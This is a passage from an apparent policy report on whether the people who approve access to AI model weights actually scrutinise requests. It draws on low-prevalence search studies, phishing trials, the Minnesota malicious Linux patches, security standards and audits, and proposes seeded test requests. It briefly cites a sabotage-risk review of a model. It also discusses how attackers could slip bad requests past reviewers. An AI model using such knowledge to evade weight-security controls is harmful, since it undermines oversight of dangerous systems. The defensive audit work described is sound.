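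People's thresholds do move in this direction, though nobody does the calculation explicitly. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the summary of a later experiment in which Wolfe and a colleague gradually varied how common targets were over 1,000 trials. People's thresholds followed the changes, while their sensitivity stayed the same. When 98% of bags in a simulated search contained a target, people raised more false alarms.

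*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made people much more reluctant to report a target but had no consistent effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may exaggerate the effect, and few experiments used a prevalence below 1%. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no prevalence effect, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

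The best evidence from people doing their ordinary jobs comes from a hospital where Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of all the cases they saw had cancer, and missed 12%. In the laboratory, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

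The radiologists also wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so lower motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses there.

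### Whether seeding makes people more alert

If people miss bad cases because they are rare, adding more might prevent some misses. This is one purpose of threat image projection, which CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) describes as a way to keep screeners attentive and motivated.

Most other remedies have failed. Wolfe's team tried seven in 2007, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more of the rare targets. That remedy interrupted the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they had lowered people's threshold for reporting a target.

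A similar burst improved airport screeners' performance. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that newly trained screeners searched five sets of images, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when banned objects were rare again.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested something closer to seeded requests in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). Students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. In one block of 250 trials, a T appeared 10% of the time. For some students, the other block added 50 test trials, scattered among the rest. Every test trial contained a T, and the student was shown afterwards where it was. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when the block included these tests, without raising more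 false alarms.

But the benefit depended on what the tests contained. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. If every test contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this, since students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the tests and did not examine more of the shapes overall.

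In the fourth experiment, 80% of the tests contained one letter and 20% the other. Students detected the common letter in 70.5% of tests at first and 78.9% later, while their detection rate for the less common letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. Students improved even when nobody told them which trials were tests or whether they had answered correctly, though feedback seemed to help with the less common letter.

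If approvers respond the same way, and a lab mostly plants requests from people who have left a project, its approvers will check the staff list but still overlook bad code. The lab's catch rate will rise on the tests it runs, but perhaps not elsewhere. The lab should vary the defects it plants and occasionally include a new kind to see whether the improvement extends to it.

Seeding at the invented lab's rate may not make approvers more alert. In the first experiment, the tests raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%, and students met one every few trials, while an approver in the invented lab meets about one a month. The hospital's test cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and the radiologists still missed 30% of the planted cancers. Evans and colleagues kept the rate low to measure ordinary performance. A lab must also choose between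 measuring ordinary scrutiny and trying to improve it.

Evidence from airports is more encouraging but indirect. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports using threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. However, the airports may have differed in other ways, and screeners see far more tests than approvers would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen each image. A lab that has two approvers review each request already uses this kind of double review.

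Some misses may have little to do with thresholds. Dewis, Hout and colleagues studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). In some tasks, people also get used to pressing the "nothing there" button and press it too soon. An approver who has clicked "approve" forty times in a row could make the same mistake. Approvers could correct it if they had a short time to take back a vote.

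The larger doubt is whether these findings apply to written requests, since nearly all of the experiments involved finding something in an image. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues found the opposite effect when people judged one item at a time. As threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer, people called more of the borderline ones threatening or unethical. Research proposals resemble access requests much more than X-ray images do.

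Lyu and colleagues found that feedback could explain the difference. They showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and cut the share of dots in the blue half of that range from 50% to 10%. Once blue dots became rare, people who were told after each answer whether they were right called fewer borderline dots blue, while people who got no feedback called more of them blue.

No experiment settles whether approvers become fussier or laxer as bad requests become rarer. They might become fussier, because they seldom learn whether they were right to approve a real request. But results from search tasks suggest they would become laxer. Caruso and colleagues found that people tended to become more reluctant to report a target as targets became rarer, even without feedback, and that feedback after every trial made this shift larger. A lab that starts seeding test requests should therefore track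 false rejections as well as catches.

### Whether a failed test teaches anything

The largest studies of people who fail a workplace test come from simulated phishing. Many companies show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link in a fake email, on the theory that people learn best just after a mistake.

*Phishing in Organizations*, the company study in which some simulated emails carried warnings, followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months. Employees who were offered a voluntary training page after falling for an email were more likely to fall for later ones, perhaps because the page gave them a false sense of security. But employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the study, so regular tests do not necessarily make people less willing to report.

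*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, published in 2025 by Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues, describes a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. Some employees got one of several kinds of training after clicking, while a control group got none. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory yearly security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

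The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, the least successful email, but about 31% clicked on one about a supposed change to the holiday policy.

In about three quarters of cases, people in the trial spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it at once. The trial therefore shows that offering this training achieves little, but not that careful training would fail. People who completed an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fail later, but they chose to complete it and may have been more careful to begin with.

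The trial also cannot show whether being tested makes people more careful, because the control group received the fake emails too. It compared ways of responding to people who failed the test.

These results apply only partly to approvers. An approver's task is to decide whether a request is legitimate, while a nurse who opens an email is trying to do something else. A debrief is also a conversation about a particular decision, so an approver cannot close it after ten seconds as they could a web page. But the studies do undermine the assumption that people learn simply by failing a test. The medical referees who received training found few extra errors, even though reviewing was the task they had agreed to do.

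A lab should use a debrief mainly to find out what to fix in the portal or the policy, and not rely on the approver's memory of one embarrassing mistake.

### The flawed patches sent to Linux

Linux is a free operating system kernel that runs on most of the world's servers. Developers send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, and maintainers decide which to accept. A maintainer reviewing a patch is in much the same position as an approver reviewing a request for access.

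In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested Linux maintainers with patches that looked like small bug fixes but were meant to introduce security flaws. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) describes the flaws as use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The researchers sent the patches from Gmail accounts, not their university addresses, and nobody at the Linux project had agreed to the test. A leading security conference accepted their paper, which called the patches "hypocrite commits".

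Four researchers from other institutions complained to the conference's chairs in late 2020. The conflict with the maintainers peaked in April 2021, when Aditya Pakki, also from the university, sent another faulty patch. One developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, then wrote, "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," and accused the university of experimenting on the project again.

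Kroah-Hartman prepared to remove 190 patches from people with university email addresses, and listed 68 more that needed checking by hand. Maintainers were told to reject new patches from the university by default. This affected people who had nothing to do with the experiment, and some of the 190 patches had fixed real bugs. The university's computer science department suspended the research and promised an investigation.

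Pakki said the new patches came from a bug-finding tool that wasn't very accurate. Kroah-Hartman did not believe this explanation, although it may well have been true. After a secret test, maintainers had good reason to suspect that any bad patch from the same group was deliberate, and an honest contributor had no easy way to prove otherwise.

Wu and Lu defended the experiment as safe. They said it had introduced no bugs into Linux, had harmed no users and had an exemption from the university's ethics board, but admitted it had wasted maintainers' time.

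The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board concluded in a May 2021 report that maintainers had rejected or ignored every faulty patch in the original experiment. One patch that the researchers had meant to be faulty was correct, because they had misunderstood how that part of Linux worked. Volunteers also rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university and found that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. Most of the rest had already been repaired or no longer mattered.

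The experiment used only a handful of patches, so it provides little evidence of how often maintainers catch malicious code. Maintainers then had to recheck 435 contributions, which took far more of their time than reviewing those patches. The researchers withdrew the paper, and IEEE, the engineering association that sponsored the conference, stated that the paper had not followed ethical guidelines.

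Some critics of the experiment still thought its subject important. Conill (2021), in *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, called for Lu's dismissal, but agreed that an attacker could earn maintainers' trust with good patches and then slip in a bad one. A lab faces the same danger from an employee with a long record of proper requests. It needs a way to test whether its approvers would catch an improper one without treating them as the university treated the maintainers.

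### Consent without giving away the test

Readers of the advisory board's report argued about whether the experiment was comparable to harmful medical research. In *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, a discussion on the news site LWN, the commenter gus3 (2021) wrote that the researchers had broken the first rule of the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 principles for experiments on people, by not getting their subjects' consent. Another reader thought the comparison was absurd for a few bad patches, and pointed out that employers send fake phishing emails without asking each employee.

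In the thread that gus3 started, one commenter explained that a workplace test differs because somebody senior has authorized it and employees have usually accepted terms of use that allow security monitoring. This is consent by role, and its weakness is that employees may have had little choice and may not remember what they signed. The maintainers had not given even this kind of consent, since they didn't work for the university and had no agreement with it.

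The 14 radiologists gave a stronger kind of consent. Before the study began, each agreed in writing that test cases might appear in their work, but nobody told them which cases were tests or when they would arrive. None reported recognizing a test case, and they missed 30% of the cancers despite knowing about the study. People can therefore give informed consent to a testing programme and still be surprised by each test.

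An AI lab can do the same when someone becomes an approver. It should explain in writing that seeded requests will appear, what the lab will record, who will see individual votes and what will happen after a miss. People should be able to decline the role, or give it up later, without harm to their careers. Approvers already in the role when testing starts need the same explanation and choice. If many of them refuse, the lab should find out why before it goes ahead.

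An approver who agrees to be tested with seeded false requests has not agreed to let testers search their social media accounts or phone them at night, so the lab should ask for consent to such tactics separately. If the lab wants to publish the results as research, it should first have an independent ethics committee review the plan, including exactly what the approvers will and won't be told.

### The case against seeding

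Even approvers who have consented may object to the tests, and some of their objections are serious.

Approvers may stop trusting their colleagues. After the Minnesota experiment, the Linux developer Guenter Roeck wrote of being "much less inclined to accept minor bug fixes from people I don't know". A lab files its tests under the names of people approvers do know, so the suspicion could spread to close colleagues. A little suspicion is useful, because a request from a stolen account also carries a familiar name. Tests can also make questions less awkward, since an engineer who hesitates to challenge a director can say that any request might be a test, and the director need not take offence. But nobody appears to have measured whether this happens, so the lab should ask approvers and requesters from time to time how the tests affect their work together.

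The tests also take time away from real work. In the invented lab, 72 seeded requests and 72 proper twins a year need 288 votes. At ten minutes each, the votes take 48 hours, or four hours per approver. If the control team needs three hours to write, check, file and later discuss each request, it spends 432 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year. This seems reasonable for weights that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but a lab with less valuable weights might sensibly run fewer tests.

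A test can delay urgent work. Suppose a deployed model starts behaving dangerously and an engineer needs its weights to find out why. An approver who spends fifteen minutes on a fake request, or hesitates because the engineer's request might be fake, could make the incident worse. The control team should withdraw its open tests as soon as an incident begins, and approvers should have a standing instruction to treat every request as real. The lab can't exempt urgent requests from testing, because a thief would then mark every request urgent. It can instead file a few urgent tests when no incident is under way.

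Blame is harder to prevent. A manager who learns that one approver let through a 60-day request may remember it at the next promotion round, regardless of policy. Individual scores are mostly luck at this volume, so the manager would often blame the wrong person. The simplest protection is to keep names from managers. The control team can discuss a miss with the approver and report only totals and causes. The lab should make an exception for evidence of dishonesty, such as messages in which two people arrange to approve a request they both know is bad, and should state that exception before testing begins.

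Fear of blame could also make approvers reject requests to be safe. If missing a test leads to an unpleasant meeting, while a wrongly rejected researcher only has to apply again, approvers have a reason to reject on weaker grounds, as they would under a rejection quota. In the worked example, an approver who expects one request in fifty to be bad catches 96% of bad requests and rejects a tenth of the proper ones. A lab that looked only at the catch rate would consider this a success, so it should publish the false-rejection rate too. Requesters should also have a quick way to get a second review. If false rejections rise after testing starts, the lab can run fewer tests or make clear that wrongly rejecting a request also counts as an error.

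The most far-reaching objection is that the lab should stop relying on human judgement. A seeded request has to break a clear written rule, and software could enforce a rule that clear. If the limit is seven days, the form could reject a 30-day request automatically, so it makes little sense to test whether tired people notice one.

Software is the right way to catch many defects, because it can check durations, staff lists and destinations every time, without fatigue or fear of the requester. But it can only check what the lab has recorded, and a manager may take a week to remove a departed engineer from the staff list. It also can't easily decide whether a project needs the weights, or whether a 400-line script does anything beyond its description. AI tools may increasingly be able to judge such things, but then the lab has to test the tools. That is much easier than testing people, since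 a tool can review thousands of bad requests in an afternoon and the test doesn't upset anyone.

Automation also changes the job of the remaining approvers. Suppose software blocks four out of five bad requests before anyone sees them. The share of bad requests among those that reach an approver falls from one in 3,000 to about one in 15,000. If the approver's expectations adjust fully, the earlier formula gives a catch rate of 43%, down from 64%. The lab is still much better off, because software and approver together stop about 89% of bad requests (80% plus 43% of the remaining 20%), compared with 64% for the approver alone. But the bad requests that get past the software are likely to be the hardest to spot, and the approver now has even less reason to expect them. A lab that automates its simple checks should therefore keep testing approvers on the defects that still need a person.

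## What current standards and audits check

No law or published standard appears to require an AI lab to test its approvers with seeded requests. Most standards and audits that apply to model weights require proof that a lab has an approval system or, at most, that staff use it, but not that approvers examine the requests.

### What the labs say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two benefits of requiring a second person's authorization: a single compromised account is less likely to expose the weights, and the requirement adds peer review. Both benefits depend on the second person paying attention. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which would slow down even a thief whose request had been approved.

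The security standard that Anthropic adopted requires plans for auditing the design and implementation of its security programme. Outside auditors had already suggested important improvements to an early design, and the company hires penetration testers to simulate attacks. It also planned to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. A catch rate covers only requests that reach an approver, so it would miss access gained through those exceptions and bypasses. Anthropic disclosed that 5.2% of its employees worked on security, but not how many requests for access to weights its approvers received or rejected.

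Anthropic has since also described its weight security in risk reports. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on the subject that includes notable controls, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions an appendix about it in a later risk report.

Other labs have published less detail. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to research storage containing sensitive model weights requires approval from more than one person. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links its recommended protections to RAND's proposed security levels. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to restrict access to a small number of experts if a model reached the highest risk category. Outsiders can't judge from these commitments to restrict access how well anyone reviews the requests.

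### RAND's security levels

RAND described five security levels, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the one before. Level 3 is aimed at criminal groups and insiders, level 4 at most operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 at the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND wrote that the levels are not a standard and that labs should use them only to judge how much protection a set of measures is likely to give.

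At level 3, several people must approve each copy of the full weights, including a key executive such as the head of information security. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and security staff must review any sensitive action before it happens, even if this causes a significant delay.

Level 4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that gives access to the weights. Without it, an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight. The delay gives colleagues time to notice a malicious change, but doesn't ensure that they check for one. At level 5, even authorized staff aren't allowed to work with the system alone.

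RAND also recommended tests that come close to measuring scrutiny. At level 3, a well-funded outside red team gets employee credentials and access to the system's design and code. RAND would also prefer that the security team stage attacks on employees to check whether employees report them. At level 4, the lab occasionally tests employees' integrity. RAND found it unclear how well such tests predict behaviour, but recommended them partly because some kinds deter misconduct.

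RAND's guidance on independent layers of defence could lead reviewers to test approvers. A level 3 lab should have two layers, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely. Reviewers test each layer separately and count the failure of either as a failure of the whole system. If a lab treats approval as one of its layers, its reviewers would have to assume that the attacker already has an employee's account and test whether the approvers stop the request. But RAND did not spell out this test, and a lab could choose two other layers.

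### The draft standard for the highest level

Thiergart and colleagues turn part of RAND's level 5 into detailed requirements. Their draft takes its dual authorization rule from the US government's catalogue of security controls and adds that one of the people authorizing an operation on the weights must be a specially vetted custodian. Custodians belong to the highest of five personnel tiers. The lab has them fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, interviews them and their references, and screens them again every 13 months. The lab must enforce dual authorization technically, either by splitting a cryptographic secret between people or with approval software.

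Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorization particularly important because private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as governments can. Vetting lowers the risk that an approver is a spy, but a loyal one may still be tired, rushed or unaware of information needed to judge a request.

The draft has stricter testing requirements for machines than for people. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, a lab must test a sample, including whether the chips reject unsigned code. This amounts to a seeded test, since the tester presents something known to be bad and checks that the chip rejects it. The draft also requires people to review all the data that detection software has quarantined, or a sample large enough to show whether the software works. It has no similar test for the people who authorize operations on the weights.

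That gap may not last. The draft is version 0.1 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special hardware. A lab could start sending seeded requests within weeks, so the test would fall outside the draft's scope. Thiergart and colleagues also leave the detailed safeguards for custodians to a separate document.

### The European code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code that providers of the most advanced AI models can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A model is exempt from the security commitments if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download.

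Companies that sign must authorize only the people and software that need access to unreleased weights, and must review those authorizations at least every six months. Managers can rubber-stamp these reviews too. The companies must also limit how many people can reach the weights through interfaces that lack special protection against copying. The chapter's security appendix does not require a second person to approve a request.

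The appendix does require security tests, including frequent red-teaming and periodic integrity testing of staff, which measures their honesty but not their attention. A lab needs regular outside reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate.

Signatories must examine their safety mitigations, the measures that keep a model from producing harmful output, in more detail. They must assess how far these measures work as planned, whether people have bypassed them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. An auditor could usefully assess approvals in the same three ways, but this part of the code covers only safety mitigations.

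The Commission may be able to learn more than the code requires labs to publish. Its powers to enforce the underlying law, including the power to request information, were due to begin in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could use that power to ask labs how they know their approvers examine requests.

### Government assessments and SOC 2 reports

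NIST publishes the US government's catalogue of security controls and a guide for assessing them, Special Publication 800-53A. For dual authorization, an assessor has to determine whether the organization has defined which actions need it and enforces it for those actions. The assessor can examine policies, system settings and audit records, interview staff, and test the mechanism.

To test dual authorization, an assessor might try to copy a file with only one approval and confirm that the system refuses. The assessor might also check that each past copy had two approvals, which would show that staff used the system. The assessor could ask how the approvers reached their decisions, but can conclude that dual authorization is enforced without knowing this.

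Many technology companies instead show their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the company's controls over security and related matters. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and the results. Anthropic has a Type 2 report.

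An accountant testing access approvals might take 25 requests from the audit period and check that an authorized person approved each one before access began. The invented lab could pass this test even if its approvers had read none of the requests. Reading the 25 requests would not help the accountant much, because if one request in 3,000 is bad, a random sample of 25 has less than a 1% chance of containing a bad one.

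The result also depends on how the lab describes its control, because the accountant tests against that description. If the description is "two people approve each request", two recorded approvals are enough. A lab could instead write that each approver confirms the requester's project and compares the requested duration with the limit, and the accountant would then need evidence of those checks. A customer reading a SOC 2 report should therefore look at the wording of the control and the test, as well as any exceptions the accountant found.

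Certification schemes for AI have similar limits. HITRUST, which certifies information security, has drafted a requirement that a company control access to deployed models according to its own policies on approvals, revocations and periodic reviews. A company with vague policies can easily satisfy this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to check whether controls on model access exist, and to examine SOC 2 or similar reports where applicable. If the accountant who wrote such a report only counted approvals, an auditor who relies on it won't learn whether approvers scrutinized the requests.

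| | Approval system exists | Staff used it | Approvers examined requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, level 3 and above | Red team tests it | Logs record every sensitive interaction | Drills and red-teaming may reveal failures |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Technical enforcement required | Not specified for dual authorization | Not specified |
| European Commission | No two-person rule | Check of authorizations every six months | Not specified |
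| US government assessment guide | Assessor establishes this | Assessor may examine audit records | Not an assessment objective |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Auditor assesses the design | Auditor tests this over a period | Only if the stated control includes it |

### What a signature proves in a financial audit

Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for longer. Many controls over a company's accounts are management review controls, in which a manager reads a report and looks for mistakes. A manager might compare each region's monthly sales with the budget, ask about large differences and sign the report. At larger US public companies, an outside auditor has to test whether such controls work.

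In 2013 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates these auditors, warned in Staff Audit Practice Alert 11 that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. The board issued the alert after its inspectors had found many weak audits of internal controls. It had made a similar point in its first standard on internal control, in 2004, noting that somebody may sign a package of payment documents after a cursory review or no review at all.

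The auditor therefore has to find out what the manager did before signing. The auditor checks what information the manager used and whether it was complete and accurate, because reading an inaccurate sales report carefully will not reveal the error. The auditor also needs to know how large a difference would make the manager investigate, and how the manager resolved the differences that were large enough.

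Suppose a region normally sells $40 million of goods a month, and the manager investigates when sales differ from the budget by more than 5%, or $2 million. If sales would otherwise have matched the budget, a $1.5 million error would not trigger an investigation, however carefully the manager reads. Auditors call this a problem of precision. The manager can do the review every month, exactly as described, and still miss an error that matters because the threshold is too high.

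An auditor of weight access can check the same things. If an approver saw only the requester's name and a ticket number, the approver had too little information. If approvers question only requests for more than 30 days, they will approve a 29-day request for a job that takes two days. If an approver raised a question, the auditor can check whether the answer came from the staff list or only from the requester.

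The board's main standard on auditing internal control, now numbered AS 2201, also ranks the kinds of test by how much evidence they usually provide. Asking people what they do provides the least, followed by watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again, which provides the most. Asking is never enough on its own. The auditor needs more evidence for a riskier control. Because a theft of weights can't be undone, approval of access to them would count as high-risk at most labs.

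An auditor could redo an approval by checking a past request against the records as they stood that day and applying the lab's policy without seeing the original decision. This may reveal that the approver failed to notice that an engineer had left or that the requested access was too long. But redoing 40 approvals will probably not turn up a malicious request, for the same reason that a sample of 25 would not.

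The financial method also works better where the reviewer often has something to investigate. Sales differ from the budget every month, so a manager who reviews them properly builds up a record of questions and answers. An approver may see dozens of proper requests in a row and have no reason to question any, so the auditor has little to inspect unless the lab uses seeded requests.

### Who gets to look

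Someone outside the approvers' management has to do this work, and proposals differ on who. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI has argued that frontier developers need an internal audit team independent of senior management that reports to the board. Such a team could read confidential access records without the lab showing them to outsiders. In early 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed audits by outside organizations with deep access to non-public information. These audits would cover both security and safety, with levels of assurance rising from time-limited reviews to continuous verification.

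Anthropic has a procedure for outside review of its risk reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of Anthropic's board, has been able to request a review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate sections on selecting reviewers, their access and the contents of a review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Trust had not requested a review.

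Outside review has happened without such a request. The evaluation group METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's February report, along with other materials, for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 did not pose a significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions, and METR assessed the evidence and reasoning. A reviewer with that kind of access could also assess a lab's claims about its approvers if the lab had measurements to share.

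Critics doubt that labs will voluntarily disclose enough. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about an earlier version of the policy, thezvi objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. Similarly, a lab that chooses its own evidence of scrutiny can report that every access had two approvals and leave out how many bad requests would also have been approved.

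Outsiders also need enough time and information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outsiders who test what models can do often get limited access to the models, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. An auditor of approvals would need less access to the model than these evaluators, but would have to see original requests, staff records and the private list of seeded tests.

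No AI lab appears to have published a catch rate for the people who approve access to its weights, or any other result on the quality of their decisions. Anthropic's figure of 13.6% came from paid testers using its coding agent, not from its own approvers. Labs have some reason to keep these results private, because a thief could use a list of the defects that approvers tend to miss. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that when developers report on models they use internally, they submit indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence, and leave them out of the public summary. Labs could report catch rates in the same way.

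## Evidence an auditor of weight access should demand

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) rank audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. At the lower levels the auditor depends heavily on information from the company, and at the highest the auditor can rule out serious deception. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider the top two not yet feasible.

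An auditor can rank evidence about approvers in a similar way. The ranking below is a proposal, because no standard contains one. As in financial auditing, it treats an auditor's own repetition of the work as stronger evidence than people's descriptions of it. The hours are rough estimates for the invented lab.

| Evidence, weakest first | What it proves | How a lab could fake it | Hours of work |
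|---|---|---|---|
| List of every route to the weights | Which kinds of access approvers get to review | Leaving a route out | 40–80 |
| Full request log, with questions, changes and withdrawals | That the right people voted, and what they asked | Deleting or backdating entries | 20–40 |
| Interviews about past decisions | What approvers know and how they say they check | Coaching | 30 |
| Random sample of approvals, decided afresh | Whether approvals were justified by what the approver saw | Adding to the records later | 60 |
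| The lab's seeded tests, with difficulty grades, false rejections and joint misses | How many known bad requests approvers stop | Easy tests, discarded failures, warnings | 480 a year |
| Seeded tests written and timed by the auditor | The same, without relying on the lab's choice of tests | Warnings | 330 or more |
| Red-team report | Whether testers who adapt can get a request approved | Ruling out the likeliest attacks | Several hundred |
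| Changes after failures, with new tests | That the lab repairs what it finds | Repairing only the case in the test | 70 per repair |

### The routes and the log

An auditor first needs a list of the routes to the weights, because approvers can't examine access that never reaches them, though the list doesn't show that they scrutinize the requests they do receive. Besides approved requests, the routes may include the accounts that run training and inference, the administrators of the key device, backups, preset policies and emergency access. Some routes may not use a network. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues limits how much data can leave the enclosed systems that hold the weights and requires encrypted physical media for larger transfers, so an auditor of such systems would also have to count drives.

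The auditor should check the lab's list of accounts with access. They can search the systems that store the weights and the keys for every account that can use them, then compare the result with the list. They can also compare the keys issued with the requests approved. If the release service issued 310 keys in a month when approvers granted 290 requests, the lab needs to explain the 20 extra keys.

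Emergency access needs separate attention because it is rare. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the US audit regulator PCAOB, says that internal control also covers infrequent processes and unusual transactions. It also says that auditors must test a control directly, because finding no errors in the accounts doesn't show that the control works. Similarly, the absence of known theft doesn't show that a lab's emergency procedure is safe. The auditor should check every emergency use in the period, including who declared the emergency, when access ended and how soon somebody reviewed it.

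The auditor should also run the search that produces the request log, or watch someone run it. PCAOB inspectors found that some audit firms had relied on computer reports without testing the queries behind them. A query that leaves out withdrawn requests will still produce a log that looks complete. The auditor can test for this by planting some requests and checking that they all appear in the log with the right times.

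### Deciding past approvals afresh

An auditor of approvals can adapt an example from the PCAOB alert, in which financial controllers review their branches' expenses every month. For some of these reviews, the auditor obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis and compares the findings with the controller's.

The auditor could draw 40 approved requests for weight access at random and mix in ten rejected ones, so that reviewers can't assume every request was approved. For each request, the auditor reconstructs what the approver could see, including the form and the linked records as they stood on the day of the decision. Two reviewers who know the policy but not the original decision then judge each request independently, answering "approve", "reject" or "cannot tell".

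If the reviewers would have rejected a request that was approved, the auditor should ask the approver about it before counting it as an error, since the approver may have known something that was not in the records. "Cannot tell" is often the more useful answer, because it suggests that no approver could have judged the request from what the portal showed. Telling approvers to read more carefully would not help with such requests. If the reviewers answer "cannot tell" for 12 of the 40 approvals, they would probably do so for between 18% and 45% of all approvals.

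The lab could add a better justification to an old request before the auditor sees it, so the auditor should work from backups or dated versions. The sample also has to cover every group of approvers. PCAOB inspectors saw audit firms test a few of a company's locations and extend the results to the rest without checking that those locations used the same controls.

Interviews rank lower because they depend on memory and honesty, but they can reveal what logs don't record, such as that an approver felt unable to refuse a director or didn't know that approvers may decline a request. The auditor should choose which decisions to discuss, preferably from the past two weeks, and ask the approver to open the portal and show how they would check the same request now. The demonstration is useful because a coached approver can recite the policy but may struggle to find a staff list they have never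 opened.

### Seeds the auditor writes and times

The lab's own seeded tests are stronger evidence than a sample of old approvals, because somebody knew the right answer in advance. But the lab chose the tests, so the auditor should read every seeded request, confirm that the control team graded its difficulty before filing it, and look for tests that the lab began but left out of its totals.

The auditor should also plant some test requests of their own. PCAOB inspectors criticized audit firms for relying on a company's internal auditors in high-risk areas, and in one example the outside firm had not repeated any of the internal auditors' tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria rather than only confirm results on measures the company picked.

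The auditor could write 70 bad requests, each paired with a similar but proper request. The control team can veto any draft that could cause harm or isn't clearly bad, but must record why. The auditor then draws 50 of the remaining pairs at random and schedules the requests at unpredictable times over six months. The control team gets one day's notice of each request, enough to register it and brief the employee who will file it. The auditor reads the approvers' votes directly from the software.

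The auditor doesn't need any access to the weights to run this test. Lab employees file the false requests, and the release service withholds the key for every one, so the auditor would need accomplices inside the lab to use a test to steal the weights. These safeguards matter because security staff may object to letting an outsider put false requests into the queue for access to the lab's most valuable asset.

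A more serious risk is that the auditor learns which false requests get through. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), describes "clean rooms" for sensitive material, where auditors work on isolated computers that log their activity and block copying and external drives. An auditor could write the false requests and study the ones that were approved there, and take away only an agreed summary. Alternatively, the lab could show the details only to its internal auditors and have outside specialists rely on the internal auditors' answers. This would expose less information, but the specialists' conclusions would be weaker evidence.

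### Repairs

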